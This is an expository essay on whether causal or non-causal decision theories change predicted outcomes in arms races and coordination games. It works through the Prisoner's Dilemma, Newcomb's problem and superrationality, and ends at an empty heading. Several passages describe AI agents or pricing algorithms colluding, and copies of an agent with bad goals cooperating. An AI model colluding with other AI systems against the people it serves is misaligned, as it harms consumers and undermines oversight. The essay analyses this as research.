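# Decision theory and competition between agents: does non-causal reasoning change the predicted outcome of races and coordination?

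## The games and the decision rules

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when it cannot be sure what each will lead to. Game theory studies the same problem when the result also depends on what other agents choose, as when two firms set prices or two states decide whether to build a new weapon. Each player in a game faces a decision problem, so predicting how the game will end requires a rule for solving that problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that decision theory underlies game theory in this sense.

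Textbook game theory usually leaves its decision rule unstated. It assumes that players decide independently, so each compares its own acts while holding everyone else's fixed. Under that assumption, two rational players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a common model of arms races, reach an outcome worse for both than mutual cooperation. Some decision theories reject the assumption for players who reason alike and recommend that they cooperate. This section uses three small games, a puzzle about two boxes, and two formulas to show why the disagreement matters.

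### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game in its simplest form consists of players, the acts open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of acts. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about, including any fondness for the other player or dislike of breaking promises. Two suspects who love each other may therefore not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which case we could not infer anything about how they reason from their cooperation.

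With two players and two acts each, the whole game fits into a table. One player (Row) picks a row, the other (Column) picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell lists Row's payoff first. Take these payoffs as the standard case of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

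A player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gains 2. If both cooperate, each ends up 1 ahead.

The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a version of it 100 times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

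If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases. Game theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

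This argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Row does not have to guess what Column will do, know Column's payoffs, or believe that Column is rational. The exact numbers also matter little. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the same table with 1 added to every payoff, which leaves every comparison unchanged.

In the table, a lone cooperator gets −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual defection. This explains much of the game's appeal as a model of arms races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of disarmament. Everyone prefers a world in which all disarm to one in which nobody does, but a single holdout can subjugate the others and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

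The second standard tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. (A strategy may be a single act or a lottery over acts, called a mixed strategy.) Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since from mutual cooperation either player can gain 1 by switching. To test for an equilibrium, one changes a single player's strategy and holds the others fixed, which again assumes independence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, an experimental study of language models that play such games against similar models, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) alter this part of the test for players who are alike.

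### The Stag Hunt and Chicken

Many races and standoffs have a different structure. In the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Column hunts stag, Row does best by hunting stag too, so Row has no temptation to exploit Column. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, but both players prefer the first. (In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4.) Lack of trust can keep the players from reaching the equilibrium they prefer. With these numbers, Row should hunt stag only if it thinks the probability that Column will do so is above 3/4, so a hunter who has no idea what the other will do and assumes even odds will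 hunt hare. An arms race has this form if each side would willingly hold back when sure that the other would too. Calling such a race a Prisoner's Dilemma makes it look more hopeless than it is.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does:

| | Column yields | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
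| **Row yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This game also has two equilibria in pure strategies, each with one driver yielding, but here the players disagree about which is better. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, so the cars collide one time in a hundred. Against such an opponent, yielding and going straight both have an expected payoff of −0.1, so neither driver has a reason to change.

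*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the concept of Nash equilibrium does not determine which one will occur. No act dominates in the Stag Hunt or Chicken, so Row's best choice depends on what Row expects Column to do, and any knowledge of how Column thinks is useful to Row. The dominance argument implies that such knowledge is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but critics of the argument disagree.

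### Newcomb's problem

A dominance argument is safe only when the columns of the table do not depend on the choice of row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example where this condition is not met. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she should not study. The argument fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Decision theorists disagree about what it means for the columns to depend on the choice of row.

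A puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb illustrates the division. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box only, or both. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it guessed that the agent would take only that box. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time.

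| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates because it yields $1,000 more in each column. Yet people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty, while those who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million.

Both of the main decision theories tell the agent to maximise expected value, meaning the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. They differ in the probabilities they use. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) says to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on learning that one performs it. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world (here, what the predictor guessed) and U(*a*, *s*) for the value of doing *a* in state *s*. Then:

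EDT: value of *a* = the sum over all *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

P(*s* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability, the degree to which one should expect *s* on the news that one does *a*. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

CDT: value of *a* = the sum over all *s* of P(*s* | do(*a*)) × U(*a*, *s*)

The term with "do" is the probability that *s* would hold if one did *a*, counting only the act's effects. Gibbard and Harper base the theory on propositions of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen" in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). When the act has no influence on the state, this probability is P(*s*), the same for every act.

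Now put in the numbers. For EDT, taking one box is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the million is there with probability 0.99:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking only one box by a wide margin. With these sums of money, it recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

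For CDT the choice cannot affect the contents of the opaque box, so the chance that it is full is some fixed number *q*:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Both boxes win by $1,000 for every value of *q*, and the predictor's accuracy drops out of the comparison altogether.

Defenders of one-boxing argue that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this unusual puzzle rewards irrational people. They say that a one-boxer who wins the million still gave up an available thousand, even if the predictor never errs. On their view, a good decision aims at a good outcome and not merely at signs of one. A causal decision theorist can even grant that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction, and still hold that taking one box afterward is a mistake. CDT is the prevailing view among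 those who distinguish the two theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but there is no consensus on the puzzle itself. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2 percent took one.

CDT and EDT recommend the same choice in most everyday decisions. A student who applies either theory will study, because studying causes better results. The two theories can recommend different choices only when a choice correlates with something it does not cause.

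### Choices that go together

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's choice plays the same role for Row as the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Row can keep 1 or give it up, and separately receives 2 if Column cooperates. Row's act does not cause Column's. But if the two think alike, Row's act may be good evidence of what Column does, and then each player faces a Newcomb problem.

The *matching probability*, *p*, is a convenient measure of this link. It is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as oneself, whichever choice that is. At *p* = 1 the players always choose alike, as exact copies would, and at *p* = 1/2 one's own choice gives no evidence about the other's. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who takes the same action as oneself 90 percent of the time, so *p* = 0.9. Using a single number is a simplification, because the chance that Column cooperates if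 Row does may differ from the chance that Column defects if Row does. In that case one needs both probabilities.

Human players seldom have grounds for a very high *p*, but software may. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code. Two copies of the same program may well meet in a game.

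"Non-causal decision theory" covers any rule that gives weight to links between choices other than cause and effect. EDT, the oldest of these rules, counts such links as evidence. Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor of timeless decision theory (TDT), has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a copy or a predictor. Updateless decision theory (UDT) adds that the agent should keep to the policy that looked best before it learned particular facts. These theories give different answers in some cases, but under both EDT and FDT, an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, while under CDT it should defect.

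The question is whether the players' decision rule changes the outcome one should predict when the payoffs stay the same. The payoffs must be held fixed because making the players kinder or fining defectors can also produce cooperation, by changing the game.

Whether non-causal reasoning changes the outcome is also a question about prediction, which people easily confuse with the question of which rule is rational. Someone who thinks CDT is correct may still predict cooperation between two programs that reason as EDT recommends. Someone who favors FDT may expect an arms race to go badly because the governments involved are unaware of FDT, or because their choices are barely linked. Kundu and colleagues keep the two questions separate. They offer a formal model of how language models respond to similarity, and say they are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent would respond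 that way. Nash drew a related distinction in written comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. The equilibrium required the two players to defect in all hundred rounds, and they did not. Nash pointed out that this did not imply that defecting would be irrational in a game played only once.

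## Does causal decision theory imply competition?

CDT tells each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma to defect, so it is tempting to conclude that causal reasoners will generally end up in arms races. That conclusion depends on several assumptions besides the decision rule. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Each agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.
2. Neither agent's choice has any causal influence on the other's.
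3. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.
4. The agents play once and cannot make a binding agreement.
5. Each agent cares only about its own payoff.
6. Therefore, every agent defects.

If a payoff covers everything a player cares about, premise 5 is true by definition. Here it helps to list only material results, such as money or security, in the table and treat each player's attitude to the other separately. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem, makes similar assumptions about its two players, Alice and Sue. They choose without communicating, are certain that the situation will never recur, and are "psychopathic", so the moral overtones of "cooperate" and "defect" should not affect anyone's view of what is rational for them.

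The conclusion follows from the premises. Let *q* be the probability that Column cooperates. Row's act has no influence on Column's, so Row, as a causal reasoner, uses the same *q* to evaluate both acts. With the standard payoffs, Row therefore expects to get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever *q* is. Because the game is played once and without a contract, no later retaliation or fine can outweigh this gain. Being selfish, Row gives no weight to the 2 that Column would receive if Row cooperated. Column reasons the same way, so both defect.

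Proponents of EDT and FDT reject the premise that only causal effects count. But someone who accepts CDT can still reject the conclusion, because the other four premises describe a situation that causal reasoners may not be in.

### When the other player can react

Similarity between the players does not make one player's choice a cause of the other's. If Row learns that Column is a copy of itself, Row may revise *q*, but it will still use the same *q* for both acts. The calculation would change if Row's decision could influence Column before Column acts.

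*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) describes two large firms that must each decide whether to cooperate or sue. If one decides to sue, the news may leak, and the other may sue too. Between individuals, guilt might show on a defector's face. Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and Row thinks that a switch to defection would leak with probability *r*, in which case Column would defect too. Row's expected payoff is then 2 × (1 − *r*) from switching and 1 from cooperating. A purely selfish causal reasoner should therefore keep cooperating if *r* is above one half.

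*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this assumption to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more. It reports that the assumption reproduces many of the regularities in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and several related games. The explanation requires only that people believe others may detect their intentions, not that they reason evidentially.

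The same point applies to some everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, discusses a job candidate who does better by being bold, because someone who expects to act boldly arrives with a confident manner. DiGiovanni replies that resolving to be bold causes the confident manner, which causes the interviewer's good opinion. A causal reasoner can see the value of such a resolution and, by the same logic, of becoming trustworthy. CDT does not support acting boldly once the interviewer has formed an opinion, merely because boldness would be a good sign.

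### What rationality predicts in other games

Not every contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, in a single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development dominates, but two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones. The dilemma appears only as risk builds up over many rounds. Whether CDT implies competition therefore depends on what it predicts in general.

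Suppose that all players are rational causal reasoners, all believe this of one another, all believe that all believe it, and so on. Game theorists call this *common belief in rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains which strategies such players could choose. A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy, so we can cross those out. Each player expects the others not to use them, which may make further strategies dominated in the smaller game that remains, and we can cross those out too. The strategies left when we can cross out no more are called *rationalizable*. In a two-player game, a player could justify each of these with some belief about the other player under which the other's choice is also rational.

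Like the dominance argument, this method assumes that players believe their choices are independent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it leaves only defection. In the Stag Hunt, it eliminates no strategies, so causal reasoners may reach either equilibrium. They may also reach neither, with one player hunting stag and the other hare, because common belief in rationality does not guarantee that their expectations are correct.

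CDT also permits all four outcomes in Chicken, including both drivers yielding and both going straight. With the payoffs given earlier, a driver should go straight if the chance that the other will yield is above 90 percent. Each driver may believe it is, because each thinks the other expects them to go straight. They then crash, even though both reasoned correctly from their false beliefs.

A Nash equilibrium rules out such mistakes, because each player's strategy must be a best reply to what the others actually do. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asked why players should be expected to reach one. Player 1 would play its part only if it believed that Player 2 would, and Player 2's choice would depend in turn on what it believed about Player 1. Aumann showed that rationality leads instead to a broader kind of equilibrium.

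Suppose a chance device picks a combination of acts and shows each player only its own part. The arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by departing from its part while the others follow theirs. Aumann illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The device chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields.

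A player told to go straight knows that the other has been told to yield, and gets 7 by obeying but would get 6 by yielding. A player told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or go straight. Obeying then gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey and never crash. Each gets 5 on average, which is more than the 4⅔ each would get in the mixed Nash equilibrium or the 4.5 each would get if a coin toss decided who had to yield.

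In Aumann's theorem, the players' private information can replace a real device. The theorem assumes that the players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. It also assumes common knowledge that each player maximises expected payoff given its information. Under these assumptions, the players' choices form a correlated equilibrium from the perspective of an observer who shares the starting probabilities but does not know what each player has learned.

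Correlating their choices in this way doesn't help the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of how Aumann defines a rational choice. He compares a player's acts while holding fixed the player's beliefs about the others, as a causal reasoner would when the acts have no influence on the other player. Under that test, a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, whatever the device has told the other. In Aumann's version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. The players could average 3 each by tossing a coin to decide who defects and who cooperates, but the one chosen to cooperate would defect instead.

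Much of the argument depends on the assumption that agents share starting probabilities, called the *common prior assumption*. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial. Aumann defends it, arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He also gives an example without a common prior in which each player expects to come out 3 ahead, even though whatever one wins the other loses. Rivals who both expect to win a conflict are in much the same position. The Prisoner's Dilemma result does not require a common prior, because defecting is a causal reasoner's best act under any belief about the other player.

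### Repetition, reputation and agreements

Many rivals meet more than once, so defecting now can cause retaliation later, and CDT takes such consequences into account. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest strategy that uses retaliation, *grim trigger*, in which an agent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

Suppose that a payoff one round from now counts γ times as much as the same payoff today, where γ is less than 1. This *discount factor* can represent impatience, or the chance that there will be another round at all. If Column plays grim trigger, the standard payoffs give Row:

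- Cooperate in every round: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- Defect now: 2 in this round, then 0 in every later round = 2

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, which means γ ≥ 1/2. If there is always a 90 percent chance of another round (γ = 0.9), cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 2. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4, which lowers the threshold to γ = 1/3.

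Repetition makes cooperation possible without making it certain. If Column will defect in every round no matter what, Row should do the same. Here is the repeated game at γ = 0.9, with each player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection:

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 10, 10 | −1, 2 |
| **Row always defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

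This is a Stag Hunt. Row should play grim trigger if it thinks the chance that Column will do so is above 1/9. If γ were exactly 1/2, Row would need to be certain that Column will play grim trigger. Allowing other strategies adds many more equilibria. A family of results known as the *folk theorem* describes which average payoffs repeated play can sustain. The range is usually very wide, so the players still have to settle on one equilibrium.

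A known final round also undermines cooperation. Neither player can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It is unclear whether rational players must reason backward this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over this question in games where players take turns. A player who sees the opponent make a move that the theory ruled out must decide what the move shows about the opponent, and some reasonable conclusions make it rational to abandon the predicted plan.

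Reputation allows third parties to retaliate too. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a model in which players interact on a social network, and if someone cheats one neighbour, other neighbours may hear of it and stop cooperating as well. This strengthens the incentive to behave well, but cooperation in the model is fragile. In computer experiments, a gradual change in the parameters could make the largest group able to sustain cooperation shrink suddenly from all the players to none. Some games also have no later round in which to retaliate, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war.

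Even then, the players may be able to change the game before they play it. They might sign an enforceable contract or take turns giving up options, as in disarmament. Taking turns works only if each side can verify the other's last step and neither side would ever do better by stopping. Such a schedule does not always exist. DiGiovanni grants that a causal reasoner will defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where it can only cooperate or defect. But DiGiovanni doubts that many real dilemmas are like this, especially for advanced AI systems, which may be able to read one another's code and cooperate depending on what they find.

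### Concern for others

Causal reasoners need not be selfish, because CDT does not specify what an agent should value. Suppose Row values each unit of Column's payoff at *w* units of its own. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 2, so Row values cooperating at 2*w* − 1 more than defecting, whatever Column does. If *w* is above 1/2, cooperating dominates, even if Row does not trust Column, resemble Column or expect to meet Column again.

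Ordinary unselfishness may not be enough to avoid a Prisoner's Dilemma, however. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Each is also based in a different town, and values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units. If both give to their towns, each fund achieves 30,000 units by its own measure. If both give to the fight against global warming, each achieves 40,000. But if one cleans its town while the other fights global warming, the first achieves 50,000 and the second only 20,000. The funds are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though both are generous. It would help if each cared about the other's goals.

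### Two meanings of "misaligned"

People who worry about advanced AI often call a system misaligned when it pursues the wrong goals. The word can also describe a group whose members together produce a result that none of them wants. Mutual defection is misaligned only in this second sense, and it can occur among agents whose goals are nearly perfect.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Humanity cares about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for choosing the lower level or 2 if the levels are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6 while the other stays at 7.

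Whatever an agent believes about its partner, some lower level is a better choice than 7. Once both agents have ruled out 7, the same is true of 6, then of 5, and so on until 0 is the only rationalizable choice. The service is then worthless, and each agent gets 2 instead of the 9 it could have had. With enough quality levels, this collapse occurs even when the agents' goals are arbitrarily close to humanity's, so correcting each agent's goals separately until they are almost right does not solve the problem.

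CDT contributes to that collapse because each agent treats its partner's choice as fixed while it considers undercutting. But CDT takes an agent's values as given and turns them into choices, so a causal reasoner may value human welfare, money or anything else. Two causal reasoners with exactly the same goal cannot be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although they may still fail to coordinate.

Cooperation between AI systems also does not show that their goals are good. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation among their pricing algorithms can be harmful. An agent with bad goals could be more dangerous if it cooperates readily with its copies.

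### Does independent optimisation breed conflict?

Soares and Fallenstein, among the best-known critics of CDT in AI safety, argue that it picks the wrong act in certain problems and so cannot define a good decision for an AI system. This claim is narrower than saying that causal reasoners will fight. One of the problems is the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic programs. The two programs must act alike, but CDT compares cooperating with defecting as if one could defect while the other cooperated.

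They add that a causal reasoner who knew it was about to be copied would foresee that it and its copy would defect against each other. In their table, which adds 1 to each standard payoff, each agent gets 1 from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation, so the agent would reprogram itself to cooperate with its copy. If it waited until after the copying, it would no longer see a reason to, since its choice would not affect what the copy did. Two agents with the same values and decision rule may thus cooperate or defect depending on when they had the chance to change themselves.

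Their other main example involves blackmail. A researcher who can predict an AI agent's behavior considers releasing a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher foresees this and makes the threat. The agent loses money, but no crash follows, so the example shows that causal reasoners can be exploited, not that they are prone to mutual destruction.

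Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, make a broader claim in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They call an approach to building AI *solipsistic* if it treats the world as a fixed source of data that does not respond to the system. In their hypothetical example, set on an evening in San Francisco in 2027, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Although each system does its own job well, hundreds of people cannot get a table while fully booked restaurants stand partly empty.

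The authors use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and this process may include competition between individuals. Their thesis is therefore that a system designed for a world that does not react is unlikely to take part well in this process, not that a superintelligent system would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could provoke responses that tip society into a worse equilibrium, which is misalignment in the sense of a bad joint outcome.

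They also argue that optimising alone is *self-undermining*: the harder a system exploits patterns in past behavior, the more reason others have to change that behavior. The formal argument assumes that others' responses hurt the system. That is plausible when rivals compete for the same tables, but it is not true in every game. In a Stag Hunt, the best response to a partner who has started hunting stag is to join in, which helps the partner.

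The design flaw that Trivedi and colleagues describe is also different from causal reasoning. If releasing a system causes restaurants to overbook, then overbooking is one of the effects that a causal reasoner should count under CDT. A causal reasoner with an accurate model of other people's reactions would do so, while a causal or evidential reasoner that mistakenly treated the world as fixed would not. Replying to a version of this objection, Trivedi and colleagues doubt that any system could predict the reactions well enough, because its release creates unprecedented situations, people adapt to the predictions themselves, and there are too many actors to model. They add that even a successful prediction would not give a system the legitimacy to impose its solution on everyone else. These are serious reasons to doubt that one optimiser can manage a society alone, but they apply whatever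 decision rule it uses.

Some of their own evidence counts against the simpler idea that independent optimisers must end up competing. They cite studies in which pricing algorithms, each learning separately and without communicating, came to set prices above the competitive level. They also cite a proof that a standard kind of learning program can learn to collude with itself in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the pricing studies, the sellers avoided a price war that would have hurt them all, and their customers paid higher prices as a result.

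## Should you cooperate with someone who reasons as you do?

In the *twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, two exact copies, Row and Column, sit in separate rooms and play the standard Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each cares only about its own payoff, and neither can influence the other. A causal reasoner here has none of the usual reasons to cooperate, such as a later round, a reputation to protect, a contract or affection. Two causal reasoners therefore defect and get 0 each.

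But Column will do whatever Row does, so the only possible results are 1 each and 0 each, and Row seems to be choosing between them. Some people find it obvious that Row should cooperate, while others find it just as obvious that Row should not give up 1 for an act that has no effect on Column's choice.

### Newcomb's problem twice over

Philosophers were already having this disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces that problem, with the other prisoner in the predictor's role.

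Lewis first restates the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. A prisoner can then say three things: (1) I can have a thousand if I want it; (2) I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it; and (3) I get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. Only the third statement is different in Newcomb's problem, where the million depends on a prediction of what I will do.

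Lewis then argues that this difference is superficial. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on some process whose outcome could have supported one. One such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. Lewis allows the replica to be imperfect, and it may be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

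The political scientist Steven Brams connected the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem in 1975, before Lewis did. He made both prisoners predictable, whereas only one player is predictable in Newcomb's problem. Brams treated one prisoner as a leader and the other as a follower, argued that this offers a way out of the dilemma, and discussed what it might mean for arms races.

If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a partner who is similar enough. Lewis himself would take both boxes and defect, however similar the two prisoners were.

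### How alike do the players have to be?

An evidential reasoner does not need an exact copy. Let *p* be the matching probability. With the standard payoffs, EDT values Row's acts as follows:

- Cooperate: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1
- Defect: (1 − *p*) × 2 + *p* × 0 = 2(1 − *p*)

Cooperating is better when 2*p* − 1 > 2 − 2*p*, or *p* > 3/4. Against an opponent who matches Row 90 percent of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. At *p* = 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 0.8, so EDT recommends defecting even though the players' choices are still correlated.

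The threshold is this high because cooperating is certain to lower Row's payoff by 1, while Column's cooperation raises it by 2. Row's cooperation must therefore be strong evidence that Column cooperates too. Column must be over 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if Row cooperates than if Row defects. If the chance that Column matches Row's act is different for cooperating and defecting, the average of the two chances must exceed 3/4.

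Lewis gives a general formula for games like this one, in which the gain from defecting is the same whatever the other player does. Let *r* be that gain divided by the benefit of the other player's cooperation. EDT recommends cooperating when the average chance of a match is above (1 + *r*)/2. The last row below uses an example from Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*.

| Gain from defecting | Benefit if the other cooperates | *r* | Matching probability needed |
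|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.909 | 0.9545 |

With the sums of money in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends cooperating even if the players resemble each other only very slightly. When a player gives up almost as much by cooperating as cooperation brings, EDT recommends it only if the players are near copies. If they are less alike than the payoffs require, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting, so it makes no difference which one the players follow.

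### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation without estimating any probabilities. Hofstadter (1985), who also tried such games on friends and readers, called this way of reasoning *superrationality*. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The game is symmetric, so every player faces the same problem.
2. All the players are rational, and they know this about one another.
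3. The problem has one rational answer, and every rational player will find it.
4. So all the players will choose alike.
5. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
6. Therefore, the rational answer is to cooperate.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hofstadter denied that this premise involves any strange kind of causation. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, an essay on the website LessWrong, quotes a passage in which he calls the idea that everyone will do as I do "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal". He also described the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union as a dilemma whose symmetry the two sides had failed to recognise.

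Superrationality and EDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, but for different reasons. An evidential reasoner needs only evidence that the other player will match its choice, whatever the reason for the match. Lewis notes that partners may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. That similarity can justify cooperation under EDT but not under superrationality. An evidential reasoner who expects most rational people to accept the dominance argument will also defect against a rational stranger, even though Hofstadter's argument implies that it should cooperate. EDT applies to any game, whereas superrationality relies on "the best common choice", which has a clear meaning only when the players' positions are interchangeable.

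Superrational players expect to choose alike, which leads them to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, hunt stag in the Stag Hunt, and yield in Chicken. Fourny (2017) proved that in symmetric games the superrational outcomes are always among those allowed by Halpern and Pass's theory of translucent players. So observers who see two players cooperate may be unable to tell whether the players are superrational or merely afraid that a plan to defect would leak.

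### The fallacy of the twins

The economist Ken Binmore calls this sort of argument the "fallacy of the twins", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1994 book of his for an extended rebuttal. On this objection, two rational players will choose alike, but if defecting is the rational choice, both will defect. Row cannot make cooperation rational by cooperating. It would be making a mistake, and a rational Column would have no reason to make the same one.

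A case the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel described in 1985 shows why this matters for EDT as well. Row is nearly certain that both players will defect, but for separate reasons. Suppose Row has a 99 percent chance of defecting, and Column has a 99 percent chance of defecting if Row defects and a 95 percent chance if Row cooperates. The players will almost certainly choose alike. Yet under EDT, the expected value of cooperating is −0.9 and that of defecting is 0.02, because Column will probably defect even if Row does not. Badici accepts the example but replies that Lewis meant players whose *reasoning* is alike, not merely their decisions.

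That reply also limits Binmore's objection. If Row knows only that Column is rational, Row's own irrational choice is no evidence that Column will choose irrationally too. But if Row and Column are two runs of the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they will make the same choice whether or not it is rational, so Row's cooperation is conclusive evidence of Column's. Hofstadter's argument is therefore weakest between rational strangers, and rival governments are much closer to strangers than to copies.

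### If causal reasoners are right, why are they poorer?

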